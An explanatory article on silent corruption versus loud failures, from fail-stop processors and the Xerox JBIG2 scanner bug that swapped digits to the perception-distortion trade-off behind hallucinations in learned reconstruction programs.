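# Believable silent errors and loud failures in learned systems

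## What separates a silent failure from a loud one?

In a silent failure, a computer system returns a wrong result that has the right format, looks correct and carries no warning. A loud failure is easy to notice because it produces a crash, an error message, a refusal or an alarm. Computer engineers first drew the distinction for hardware and ordinary software, and it now matters a good deal for machine learning. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* contrasts a failing server that crashes with a self-driving car's vision system that keeps running and classifies a truck as sky.

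A photograph of a car's number plate ending in 3, taken from too far away and then damaged in storage, might survive in three versions. The first is a file that will not open. The second opens as a JPEG, but heavy compression has broken the picture into square blocks and smeared the last character, which could be a 3 or an 8. The third is clean and sharp, but wrongly shows the last character as an 8.

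The file that will not open is a loud failure, because the user loses the picture and knows it. The blocky JPEG has visible degradation, meaning damage such as blur, blocks or garbled letters that shows the viewer where not to trust the output. The clean picture is silent corruption, a wrong output that is well formed, looks right and comes with no warning. In one respect it is worse than the smear, which at least left the reading of the 3 uncertain. A viewer could find the error only by comparing the picture with the ground truth, the original content used to judge an output (here, the metal plate itself).

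Errors of this sort occur in real number-plate work. Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, filmed passing vehicles at a Brazilian university and ran the most distant shots through super-resolution programs, which produce a sharper, larger image from a low-resolution one. The programs redrew a W as a K and a Q as an O. A text-reading program got 2.2% of the distant plates entirely right before enhancement and 29.9% after the best enhancement. About seven plates in ten therefore still had at least one wrong character, but enhancement doesn't explain all of these errors, since the same reading program also failed on 14.8% of the close-up shots.

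*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) distinguishes "signaled" failures, which come with a warning, from "unsignaled" ones. It uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all. Recent writing on AI mostly uses the term in nearly the opposite sense, for wrong output delivered without warning, as does *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the servers that run language models.

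### Wrong, wrong-looking, and known to be wrong

People often confuse whether an output is wrong, whether it looks wrong, and whether the system that produced it contains any signal of the error.

Checking whether the output is correct requires the ground truth, which users normally lack; they rely on the photograph because they can't check the plate itself. Whether the output looks wrong is an unreliable guide, since a wrong digit can look sharp and a genuine plate with a bent digit can look forged. The third question is whether the system's internal state showed any uncertainty. Suppose an enhancement program draws a crisp 8 where the real digit is a 3. If it rated 8 at 51% and 3 at 49%, the uncertainty was present but left out of the image, and a designer could recover it. If it rated 8 at 99%, there was almost no uncertainty to report, and only an outside check would help.

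The last two questions also have different answers for the blocky JPEG. It looks damaged, but the program that opened it has no signal of trouble, because it decoded the file exactly as the format prescribes.

*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. "Hallucination" usually means realistic content that neither the input nor the facts support, which describes only the output. The paper also considers whether the process behind the output gave a detectable signal before the model committed to its answer. It calls a hallucination with such a signal "governable" and one without it ungovernable. The idea comes from control engineering, where engineers judge a design partly by whether operators can detect a fault before it does damage.

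### Fail-stop machines and their opposite

Engineers who build reliable services from unreliable parts decided long ago that a failing part should stop. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) described a processor that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) broke this into separate requirements: the processor halts instead of passing on an erroneous result, other processors can tell that it has halted, and part of its storage survives so that another machine can take over the work.

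Schneider approximated such a processor by running the same program on several processors and comparing their results. To withstand k faults, k + 1 processors run the program, and each sends a request to 2k + 1 storage processes whenever it has a value to save. If all k + 1 requests arrive and agree, the storage processes save the value. If one is missing or different, they record a failure and signal the whole group to halt. With k = 1, two processors run the program and a single disagreement stops both. This is only an approximation because enough simultaneous faults can defeat any finite set of checks, and Schneider added that most real processors did not come close to the ideal.

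A fail-stop component halts when it fails, but other faulty components keep running and emit wrong values. These faults belong to the class of Byzantine failures, in which a faulty component may do anything. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) compares how many copies a service needs in each case. If components are fail-stop, a service survives t faults with t + 1 copies, because at least one copy still answers and every copy that answers is right. If faulty components can emit wrong values, the service needs 2t + 1 copies, so that the correct ones always form a majority. Surviving ten faults then takes 21 copies instead of 11. Both counts assume that the copies fail independently.

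Most software treats its processor as fail-stop, meaning that it either computes correctly or halts. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported from Google that some processor cores pass their factory tests but later compute wrong results, with no other symptom. Such cores are extremely rare, but a large fleet contains enough of them to cause trouble. At Facebook, a fault of this kind sometimes gave valid files a size of zero, so entries went missing from a database. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), the company's account of such faults, notes that the affected machines had no logs or health data pointing to the problem.

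The hardware that runs AI has the same weakness. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how a stray particle can flip a bit in a sum while a graphics processor is still computing it. Error-correcting memory protects data in storage, so it stores the wrong sum as a valid value and reports no error. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the faults that Meta's engineers had to resolve when they added a new type of AI processor to their fleet.

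### Why a learned model nearly always returns something

Those cases involve a broken part, but a learned model can produce silent corruption even when every part works, as in the number plate example.

A codec is a pair of programs, an encoder that compresses data and a decoder that rebuilds it. Lossy compression, the usual kind for photographs, permanently discards some information. JPEG cuts a picture into small squares and describes each as a mixture of fixed wave patterns. Under heavy compression, the encoder drops the finer patterns, and rebuilding the picture from only the coarse ones produces blocks and smears. JPEG contains no description of what digits look like, so a decoder that lacks the detail of a 3 cannot draw a crisp 8 in its place.

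A learned codec or enhancement program does have such means. Its training on many images leaves it with a prior, that is, a store of what images usually look like, which fills in what the input lacks. Bayes' rule shows the division of labour. For a damaged image y and a possible original x,

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x).

The first factor on the right measures how well x would explain the damaged image, and the second, the prior, measures how common such originals are. When the smear fits a 3 and an 8 equally well, the first factor is the same for both, so the choice depends only on the prior. If 8s were slightly more common in the training images, a program that always picks the likelier original will turn every such smear into an 8, including those that were 3s.

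Designers want priors because priors are often right. Older Brazilian plates have three letters followed by four digits, and one of the programs that Nascimento and colleagues tested was penalized during training for confusing letters with digits. It should therefore tend to read a smudge that might be a B or an 8 as a B near the start of the plate and as an 8 near the end. The layout doesn't help it tell a 3 from an 8, because both are digits.

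A generative model produces new examples of the kind found in its training data, such as pictures, speech or text. When it restores a damaged input, it produces a complete, realistic example that fits that input. Several examples may fit, but the user typically sees only one.

The construction of these models fixes the form of what comes out. An image decoder turns any suitable set of numbers into a full grid of pixels, and a language model always has a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Nothing in this tests whether the input made sense. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, show the point in simple arithmetic. Most of them end in a step called softmax, which converts raw scores into shares that add up to one. Imagine a digit reader that measures how far an image lies from a typical example of each digit, and gives each digit a share proportional to e^(−distance).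 A clear 3 might lie at distance 4 from the typical 3 and at distance 12 from the other nine digits. Its share for "3" is then

e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + 9e^(−12)) ≈ 0.997.

A photograph of a hedge might lie at distance 104 from the 3 and 112 from the rest. Softmax uses only the differences between distances, so the classifier also labels the hedge a 3, again at 0.997. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes this as a closed world with no "none of the above". *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites papers going back to 2016 warning that softmax probabilities are a poor guide to whether a model is right. Such a classifier can't decline to answer unless its designers add a reject option or train it to abstain.

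A generative model can also turn another component's loud failure into a silent one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which a web server rejected a request and returned an error page. A logging bug stored that page with the day's news material. A language model then wrote a fluent industry analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the user received it as a routine digest. Every automated test had passed. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". Four of the 22 silent incidents in eight weeks were of this type, and about 70% of the silent failures were discovered when a person reading the output noticed something odd. These figures come from one system, whose own operator classified the incidents, so the proportions may not hold for other systems.

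Schneider's remedy of comparing copies also works less well for learned models, because they do not fail independently. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined coding agents, language models that edit software on their own, and found that five runs of one model on the same task tended to produce nearly the same wrong fix. A vote among those runs would confirm the error. Comparing different models would catch more errors, since only one of the four models tested failed on each of 16 tasks, but all four failed on another eight tasks in every run.

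### Five flagged errors against two unflagged ones

A total error rate hides all of this. Suppose two systems each read 100 number plates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs with a warning | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs that pass as correct | 0 | 2 |
| What the user must do | Check 5 marked outputs | Check all 100, or live with 2 hidden errors |

B has a much lower error rate. But suppose one check takes c minutes, and each wrong output that someone acts on takes h minutes to undo. System A takes 5c minutes of the user's time. System B takes 2h minutes if the user trusts it and 100c if the user checks everything. A takes less time whenever h exceeds 2.5c. If a check takes a minute and a fine sent to the wrong driver takes an hour to undo, A takes five minutes, while B takes two hours if the user trusts it or 100 minutes if the user checks everything.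 B is better only when errors are very quick to undo or checks are very slow. This calculation somewhat favors A because it assumes no false alarms and an original to check against. Without the original, A's user has 95 good readings and five gaps.

B's user may not know that the figure is two. *FailureAtlas* observes that issue trackers and reliability statistics undercount silent failures because nothing flags them.

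*ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) reports a real pair of this kind. In the contest, 99 teams read 3,000 distant plates and attached a confidence score to each reading. The winner read 82.13% of the plates entirely right and the seventeenth-placed team 77.30%, or roughly 536 errors against 681. But the winner's average confidence was only 6.67 percentage points higher on right readings than on wrong ones, compared with 22.80 points for the seventeenth-placed team. The organisers used this gap only to break ties. A police force that can check doubtful readings by hand might reasonably prefer the seventeenth-placed entry. It would first want to know how many of the 681 errors a given confidence cut-off would catch and how many correct readings it would flag, which can't be worked out from the gap between two averages.

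Warnings matter at least as much when the recipient is another program. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools that AI agents call during a task. Some tools returned an error message, and others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. The second figure probably overstates how often they noticed the wrong value, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. The six models were older or smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, which may well do better. When Kraishan instructed one pair of models to check every tool result, the share of wrong values they caught went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

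## How did office scanners change digits unnoticed?

In July 2013, staff at a company scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office copier and scanner. The plan gave the floor area of each room in a small box. On the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, and the clearly larger room next to it as 14. The digits were sharp and sat neatly in their boxes. The computer scientist David Kriesel published the originals and the scans side by side in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*.

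Before scanning, three of the rooms were labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, according to The Recycler's *Xerox MFPs and scanners can alter numbers on scanned documents* (2013). Infopackets' *Flaw Results In Xerox Scanners Making Costly Errors* reported that all three had the same area after scanning. The large room's label now had a 14, so the machine had probably pasted the 14.13 label over the other two.

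Kriesel had switched off optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of an image of text into text, so the scanner had changed the picture itself. A WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, so scanning the plan twice on it and comparing the results, as with Schneider's paired processors, would not have revealed them. A WorkCentre 7556 gave different wrong numbers in each of three runs.

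Kriesel also found a cost table, already several weeks old, in which a 65 had become an 85. Xerox later traced the errors to a bug that had been in its software for eight years. Reseller data suggested that hundreds of thousands of the machines were in use. The list of affected products in Xerox (2013) has 14 entries, most of them families of machines. Printing, copying and ordinary faxing worked correctly, and only scans saved as files could contain the errors.

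### How JBIG2 stores a page of text

The scanners saved pages in JBIG2, a standard format for black-and-white images. A page of text repeats the same few dozen shapes many times, and JBIG2 saves space by storing each shape once. Ye and Cosman (2003), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Text Image Compression With JBIG2*, describe the steps:

1. The encoder cuts the page into symbols. A symbol is a connected patch of black pixels, usually one character.
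2. It compares the symbols and groups those that look alike. A simple measure of likeness is the percentage of pixels that differ, and two symbols match if this falls below a chosen threshold.
3. It stores one representative of each group in a "symbol dictionary".
4. For every symbol on the page, it records a position and the number of a dictionary entry.

The decoder rebuilds the page by drawing the listed entries at the listed positions.

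In the mode called pattern matching and substitution, the file contains nothing more, so every member of a group comes out as a copy of the representative. Soft pattern matching also stores what amounts to an image of the difference between each symbol and its representative, which the decoder uses to restore the symbol's own pixels. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left this step out. He had no access to the company's code, but the scans in his *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings* support him, because groups of digits on one page match pixel for pixel. The page had already gone through a printer and a scanner, so small random flaws should have made every digit different.

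### A 6 that passes for an 8

A grid of 5 by 7 pixels is enough to show how a scanner can substitute the wrong digit. This is only an illustration, since neither Kriesel nor Xerox gave the scanners' actual threshold.

```
  6        8      difference
.###.    .###.      .....
#....    #...#      ....#
#....    #...#      ....#
####.    .###.      #....
#...#    #...#      .....
#...#    #...#      .....
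.###.    .###.      .....
```

The 6 and the 8 differ in 3 of 35 pixels, or 8.6%. With a threshold of 20%, one of the settings that Ye and Cosman tested, the encoder treats them as the same symbol. If the 8 is the representative, the file records "entry 8 at this position" for the 6 as well, and the decoder draws a perfect 8. Only three pixels are wrong, but a 65 has become an 85. With soft pattern matching, the file would also hold the three differing pixels, and the decoder would restore the 6.

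A threshold of 5% would keep the digits apart. It would also separate two 6s if dirt changed two pixels in one, because two pixels are 5.7% of the grid. The encoder would then store many near-duplicates, and the file would grow. Ye and Cosman measured this trade-off on 12 scanned pages, counting a substitution error whenever a person would see a different character from the original.

| Method | Average file size | Substitution errors |
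|---|---|---|
| Substitution, 20% threshold | 10,105 bytes | about 3% |
| Substitution, 20% threshold, with shape checks | 13,434 bytes | 0.25% |
| Substitution, 10% threshold | 16,687 bytes | 0.12% |
| Soft pattern matching, lossy, with shape checks | 13,024 bytes | 0.04% |

At a 3% error rate, a page of 2,000 characters has 60 wrong characters, and Ye and Cosman found such pages confusing to read. At 0.12%, the same page has two or three and looks normal. So a better encoder makes fewer errors, but it also removes the obvious garbling that might have alerted a reader to the rest. Wrong digits are the hardest errors to notice, because a wrong letter often misspells a word, whereas 65 and 85 are both plausible numbers.

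One of the shape checks counts enclosed holes, which tells a b from an h. It would also tell a 6 from an 8, which have one and two holes, but not a 3 from a 5, which have none. The soft method in the last row still produces some errors because this version alters some pixels before storing them. It took 156 seconds a page on the computer Ye and Cosman used, compared with 10 seconds for substitution with shape checks.

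The designers of the format knew about the risk. The JBIG Committee's *14492 FCD* (1999), a late draft of the standard, describes "substitution errors", in which the encoder replaces one character with another and a human reader misreads it. That was about six years before the bug entered Xerox's software. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Lossy/lossless coding of bi-level images* (2019), has the same passage. It specifies only how a decoder must behave and lets each manufacturer decide when two symbols count as the same. A decoder that draws the false 8 is therefore working correctly, and no test of the file's format would find a fault.

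In *The Emerging JBIG2 Standard*, Howard, Kossentini and colleagues (1998) had promised lossy files up to eight times smaller than existing lossless formats allowed, with "imperceptible loss of quality". A substituted digit is also imperceptible to a reader who doesn't have the original.

The encoder built its dictionary from the scanned page, with no training data and no prior about what digits look like. Its errors went unnoticed because it filled gaps with complete, sharp characters instead of blurred ones. Learned codecs can make the same kind of error with a much larger stock of shapes and textures.

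### Were the factory settings safe?

Kriesel told Xerox about the altered numbers on 25 July but heard of no solution for a week. He published his findings on 1 August, and readers around the world soon wrote that their machines did the same.

The scanners offered three image-quality settings, "normal", "higher" and "highest", and "normal" compressed the most. Kriesel's test scans were 21 KB at "normal", 34 KB at "higher" and 67 KB at "highest". On 6 August he spoke to Rick Dastin, a vice president at Xerox, and Francis Tse, who designed its imaging systems. According to Kriesel's *Conference call with Xerox*, they told him that "normal" used JBIG2 and could swap characters, and that Xerox had accepted this to keep files small. The other two settings used a different method. The factory default was "higher", so somebody at the company with the construction plan must have changed it.

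According to that account, the customer had picked a risky setting. Dastin said publicly the next day that users would "not see a character substitution issue" at the factory defaults, which Xerox defined as "higher" at a resolution of at least 200 dots per inch.

Two days later Kriesel got false 8s from a WorkCentre 7545 on the "higher" setting at 300 dots per inch. Before publishing, he sent Tse his test page and a record of every setting. Tse agreed that the settings were as Xerox intended, and Xerox then saw the errors on its own machines. On 11 August, Kriesel's *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* reported the same errors on "highest", the only setting not yet in doubt. The next day, according to his *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug*, Dastin and Tse told him that a software bug caused the errors and affected every setting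 on many models.

In its question-and-answer sheet of 13 August, Xerox no longer ruled out errors at the default settings, but called them "unlikely" for normal office documents. It attributed them to "stress documents", meaning pages with small type, poor legibility, stray pixels or repeated scanning. Kriesel's test page partly fit this description, since it used 7-point type and he had printed it from an earlier scan. He accepted that the resulting flaws might have contributed to the errors, but the 6s on the paper were still perfectly readable. His tests prove that the default settings could alter digits, but not how often this happened on ordinary pages, and Xerox gave no rate in its sheet either.

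### Why the warning did not work as an alarm

Xerox had published warnings about character substitution. On 6 August a reader told Kriesel about a short notice in his copier's administration panel, and Xerox pointed out two more in a manual of about 300 pages.

The notice appeared only when someone changed the compression setting in that panel, so an employee who later scanned an invoice didn't see it, and neither did the person who received the file. Anyone who did see it was choosing a mode called "normal", a name that doesn't suggest a risk. Kriesel found no such notice for the "higher" and "highest" modes.

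Xerox's support staff didn't know about the problem either. Helpdesk employees were amazed when they reproduced it on their own devices. Kriesel wrote that he would never have published if one of them had told him to switch to the "higher" quality setting. The bug in the other settings might then have stayed hidden for longer.

He suggested that Xerox either remove the lossy method or keep it, make users dismiss a message before every scan that used it, and put a watermark on the file. The watermark would at least have reached the recipient, but it would have marked good and bad pages alike. The reader would still have had to check every number against the paper, much like the user of System B in the earlier example.

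### How people noticed

Both discoveries depended on other information that happened to be on the page. The drawing showed which room was larger, so the label of 14 could not be right. The cost table listed its figures in ascending order, and the 85 broke the sequence. Consistency checks like these are useful well beyond scanners, but an altered figure on an invoice or in a table of doses may have nothing beside it to contradict it.

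Careful inspection did not catch every false digit. Kriesel published the cost table as an example of one, but missed another in the same image. Readers wrote to tell him that a 60 had become an 80. For a more systematic test, he printed a page of known numbers, scanned it, ran OCR on the scan and compared the output with the original list. He still had to check the mismatches by hand, because the OCR program also made errors.

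An expert can look in an old file for pixel-for-pixel copies, which show that the scanner reused a patch. But the expert can't tell from the copies whether the reuse was wrong, because a 6 pasted over another 6 leaves the same trace as a 6 pasted over a different digit.

### The patch and the German ruling

Kriesel tested Xerox's patch on 19 August and found that it removed pattern matching completely. Xerox released the first patches three days later. It sold through many independent dealers and had no central list of customers, so nobody knew how many machines received the update. A patch also couldn't repair existing scans, because the files had never contained the original pixels.

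According to his notes, Kriesel told Tse during the call that if he disputed a document stored in JBIG2, nobody could prove him wrong. Tse agreed and called it a matter of probability. Kriesel also argued that such scans had no legal value even if every digit was right, though he described his legal analysis as amateurish.

The PDF Association, an industry body, reported in April 2015 that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had prohibited both "pattern matching and substitution" and "soft pattern matching", with effect from 16 March. The rule is now part of the BSI's guideline on "replacement scanning", in which an office scans its papers and then destroys them. Version 1.1 of the guideline (BSI, 2017) bans any compression method that uses "symbol coding", because a faulty or imprecise encoder can swap characters, and even with a correct one there is no reliable way to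 confirm that the scan matches the paper.

The rule prohibits a technique, not the JBIG2 file format, and the PDF Association understood that JBIG2 files made without pattern matching were still acceptable. The guideline also leaves long-term archiving out of its scope, so Kriesel's timeline isn't quite accurate in describing the rule as a ban on JBIG2 for archiving. By its own terms, the guideline is only a recommendation unless a law provides otherwise. One law comes close to making it binding on federal authorities. It lets them replace paper with scans if they follow the state of the art, and the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, notes that the guideline can be taken to define this.

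The ban looks too broad in one respect, because it covers soft pattern matching, which can restore every pixel exactly. But an encoder may also alter symbols before storing them, as Ye and Cosman's lossy version did, and the finished file wouldn't necessarily show the change.

The BSI still permits other lossy methods, including those that blur, so in effect it tolerates visible degradation but not silent corruption. The same guideline requires a quality check before anyone destroys the paper. Its examples of problems to look for are missing pages, poor legibility, lost connections between documents and damaged files, so a check of this kind would miss a clear 8 that had replaced a 6.

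## Why do realistic reconstructions hide their errors?

Suppose a smeared character on a number plate has a 60% chance of being a 6 and a 40% chance of being an 8, and nothing else in the photograph helps to decide. A reconstruction program might return the weighted average of the two digits. The strokes they share come out black and the few pixels that differ come out grey, so the viewer can see that the reading is in doubt. The program might instead always draw a crisp 6, its best guess, and be wrong 40% of the time. Or it might pick a digit at random with those same probabilities. It would then be wrong 48% of the time, because it would turn a 6 into an 8 in 24% of cases (0.6 × 0.4) and an 8 into a 6 in another 24%.

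Coding the 6 as 0 and the 8 as 1 puts the three outputs on one scale. The average is 0.4, which misses a 6 by 0.4 and an 8 by 0.6, so its mean squared error is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

A crisp digit is off by either 0 or 1, so its mean squared error equals its error rate, which is 0.40 for the best guess and 0.48 for the random draw. The average has a mean squared error of 0.24, exactly half that of the random draw.

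Training a program until its outputs pass for real images pushes it away from the grey average and towards drawing the digit at random, even though a random draw is wrong more often than the best guess and no sharper. A program that turned every such smear into a 6 would produce too few 8s, and someone who compared a large batch with real plates could notice. Only the random draw gets the proportions right. The digit is equally uncertain in all three cases, but only the average shows that uncertainty.

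### The trade-off between realism and accuracy

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. Distortion is the average measured difference between an output and the ground truth. Perceptual quality ignores the ground truth and describes how closely the outputs as a whole resemble real images. One way to measure it is a guessing game, in which an observer sees an image that is equally likely to be real or a program's output, and says which. The best possible observer is right with probability

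½ + ½ d(real images, outputs),

where the distance d runs from 0, when the two collections have the same make-up, to 1, when they have nothing in common. In the digit example this observer always recognises the grey average, is right 70% of the time against the constant 6, and does no better than a coin toss against the random draw. As the squared error goes from 0.24 to 0.40 to 0.48, the observer's success falls from 100% to 70% to 50%.

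For any restoration task, the perception-distortion function gives the best realism available at a given level of distortion:

P(D) = the smallest d(real images, outputs) among programs whose average distortion is at most D.

Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never rises as D grows. P(D) is also convex for the usual ways of measuring d, so the last step towards perfect realism requires the largest loss of accuracy. A program already at the limit can improve its realism only by becoming less accurate, and its accuracy only by becoming less realistic.

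A better measure of distortion would not remove the trade-off between distortion and realism. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that a codec that minimises any distortion measure produces artefacts on some data unless the compressed file allows perfect recovery. However, Blau and Michaeli found the trade-off milder for measures that compare images more by content than by pixels.

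Their test on noisy handwritten digits shows that avoiding blur is not enough for realism. The collection held 54,000 digits and 5,400 blank squares. Averaging over the possible originals gave blurry digits. A program that chose the single most probable image returned more and more blanks as the noise increased. Blanks were only 9% of the collection, but they were all identical, while every handwritten digit was slightly different. This made the blank by far the most common single image.

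They then trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training minimised distortion plus λ times a penalty for images that the second network could identify as generated. As λ rose from 0 to 0.3, the restored digits went from "blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate". Sixteen super-resolution programs showed the same pattern on photographs. None had both the lowest distortion and the highest realism, and the most realistic had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate.

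Perfect realism never has to raise the squared error by more than this factor of two, because drawing at random from the possible originals, in proportion to their probabilities, always achieves perfect realism at that factor. The increase can be smaller. If a second, equally common kind of smear is an 8 with probability 0.6, a program that picks the more likely digit each time returns 6s and 8s in equal numbers, as on the real plates. Its error is 0.40, compared with 0.48 for random drawing. Its output as a whole looks perfectly realistic, although every smear of the first kind becomes a 6.

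Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, extended the argument to codecs. A codec can make its output more realistic only by increasing distortion or using more data. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, give the exact increase in squared error for one common case, where the encoder and decoder share no random numbers and realism has to hold for whole sequences of data. If the least possible error at some file size is D, the least possible error with perfect realism is 2D. Only the decoder needs to change, from averaging to drawing at random.

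A designer can also choose an intermediate setting, and so decide how much of the doubt stays visible. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) gives the lowest squared error possible at any required level of realism, and shows how to build the best intermediate programs from the two extremes. The average has an error of 0.24, and blending it half and half with the random draw raises this only to 0.30. For the smeared digit, the blend has the value 0.2 or 0.7, so some grey remains.

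### How much uncertainty realism adds

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, studied how unpredictable the errors are instead of how large. They define the inherent uncertainty of recovering an original X from a measurement Y as

N(X|Y) = (1/2πe) · e^(2h(X|Y)/d),

where h(X|Y) is the entropy, or spread, of the possible originals once the measurement is known, and d is the number of values in the signal. For a single number with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, N is simply the variance. If the measurement settles what the original was, the inherent uncertainty is zero. Otherwise no program can get below it.

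Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the uncertainty of a reconstruction's error, which is the difference between the output and the original. For a given level of realism, this uncertainty is at least η times the inherent uncertainty, where η is 1 when realism does not matter and rises to 2 when realism is perfect.

Their worked example has an original with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement equal to the original plus noise. Let the noise also have variance 1, and suppose the measurement reads 2. The best estimate of the original is 1, because on average half of the reading is noise. The possible originals spread around that estimate with variance 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which is the inherent uncertainty. A program that always returns the estimate has errors with this variance, but its outputs lack the natural spread of real originals. To look realistic, it has to add random noise of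 its own. If P is the permitted departure from perfect realism, the least possible uncertainty is

U(P) = 0.5 × [1 + (P + 1 − √((P + 1)² − 1))²].

| Permitted departure from realism | Variance the program adds | Uncertainty of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.5 |
| P = 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| P = 0 (perfect realism) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The added half comes from the program's own randomness. A user who still has the measurement loses nothing, because the variance of the original given the measurement is still 0.5. A user who receives only the realistic output is worse off. In this example the output has a correlation of 0.5 with the original, which leaves a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 even for someone who knows how the program works. Someone who treats the output as the original has errors with variance 1. This is a good reason to keep the raw measurement after making a reconstruction.

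Blau and Michaeli found that perfect realism at most doubles the error, while Cohen and colleagues found that it at least doubles it. They measure error differently and also set different standards of realism. Blau and Michaeli compare all outputs with all real images, while Cohen and colleagues compare them separately for each measurement. The program that handled two kinds of smear would fail this stricter test, because it returns only 6s for a smear that hides an 8 in 40% of cases. Only the random draw is perfectly realistic under the stricter standard, and it exactly doubles the squared error.

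Cohen and colleagues also tested super-resolution programs and programs that fill in missing parts of pictures, and none achieved both high realism and low uncertainty. This evidence is weaker than the theorem because the entropy of whole images is very hard to estimate, so they mostly plotted an upper bound. Entropy also does not distinguish a false digit from harmless grain, which makes uncertainty in this sense only a rough measure of hallucination.

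### Which originals fit one measurement?

These theorems describe averages over many images. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, examined what a program can get wrong on a single measurement. An inverse problem is the task of recovering a signal from measurements that do not fully determine it. They write the measurement as

y = f(x) + e,

where x is the original, the forward model f describes what the instrument does to it (blurring and shrinking, for example), and e is noise of size less than ε. The feasible set of y contains every realistic signal that could have produced it:

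F_y = {realistic x : |y − f(x)| < ε}.

The diameter of this set is the distance between its two most different members. If the set has only one member, the measurement determines it uniquely.

Suppose the noise stays below 1 unit and the blurred versions of a 6 and an 8 differ by 1.5 units. A measurement halfway between them is 0.75 units from each, so either digit could have produced it. If the blurred versions differed by 2 units or more, no measurement could be less than 1 unit from both.

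An obvious way to check a reconstruction is to run it through the forward model and compare the result with the measurement. Iagaru and colleagues call a reconstruction "consistent" if the two agree to within the noise. But if the plate has a 6 and the program draws an 8, the blurred 8 is only 0.75 units from the measurement, exactly as far as a blurred 6 would be, so both would pass the check.

This check catches gross inventions, but it can't expose an error that doesn't show up in the measurements, even if it would be obvious to someone who had the original. Iagaru and colleagues proved that a consistent program can add a false detail only if the detail changes the noise-free measurement by at most 2ε. If the program's outputs are also realistic, the false detail can't be larger than the diameter of the feasible set.

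Hallucination here means the transfer of a false detail from one realistic signal to another. The signal with the false detail must itself be realistic. Over some range of noise, the program's outputs must be within a distance η of this false signal and at least η from the true one. For at least one noise value, the program must return the false signal exactly.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* gives an exact condition for when a consistent program with realistic outputs transfers the detail, for η up to half the detail's size. This happens if and only if the program reproduces the false signal perfectly for at least one of the noise values in question and to within η for all of them. If a program reliably returns an 8 when the plate has an 8, it will also return an 8 when a 6 happens to give the same measurements, so its accuracy on the 8 causes its error on the 6. The paper builds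 on *The troublesome kernel* (2020), which described a trade-off between accuracy and stability in such problems.

### Why some false details are inevitable

If the two most different members of a feasible set are 10 units apart, any single output is at least 5 units from one of them. If that one was the original, the output is wrong by at least 5 units. Training cannot prevent this error, because both members can produce the same measurement.

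Iagaru and colleagues proved this for programs that always return something realistic. Such a program will transfer false details, at any η below half the diameter, if its output barely changes when the noise changes. The same holds if its outputs are consistent and, when it returns several for one measurement, lie close together. Engineers usually want these properties. Because of the first condition, training a program on noisy inputs to make it more stable does not protect against hallucination.

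In the theorem, "small" false details are small relative to the feasible set, so if the set contains a 6 and an 8, the false detail can be the whole difference between them. The theorem also guarantees only that some feasible original will be misrepresented and does not give a probability. An 8 with a probability of 0.4 counts the same as one with a probability of 0.0001, so a wide feasible set does not by itself mean frequent errors.

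The theorem points to feasible sets with more than one member, rather than neural networks, as the cause of hallucinations. Its limit applies equally to older methods without neural networks, and it disappears if every feasible set has just one member, which only a better instrument, less noise or a narrower range of possible originals can achieve. *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors* instead calls hallucinations an "inescapable consequence" of using deep neural networks for such problems.

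### Measuring the ambiguity

Iagaru and colleagues estimate the size of feasible sets with two algorithms. Algorithm 1 applies the forward model to each image in a collection of realistic images, records which measurements in a given list the result matches to within the noise, and computes the distance between any two images that match the same measurement. Algorithm 2 finds the largest of these distances for each measurement. For the 6 and 8 drawn earlier on a 35-pixel grid, this distance is three pixels, so any output is at least 1.5 pixels away from one of them.

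The estimate can only be too small, because the collection may lack some possible originals. It approaches the true diameter as the collection grows, provided the images cover every kind of original. A large value therefore indicates that large errors are possible, but a small value does not rule them out. If no image in the collection matches the measurement, the method gives no estimate.

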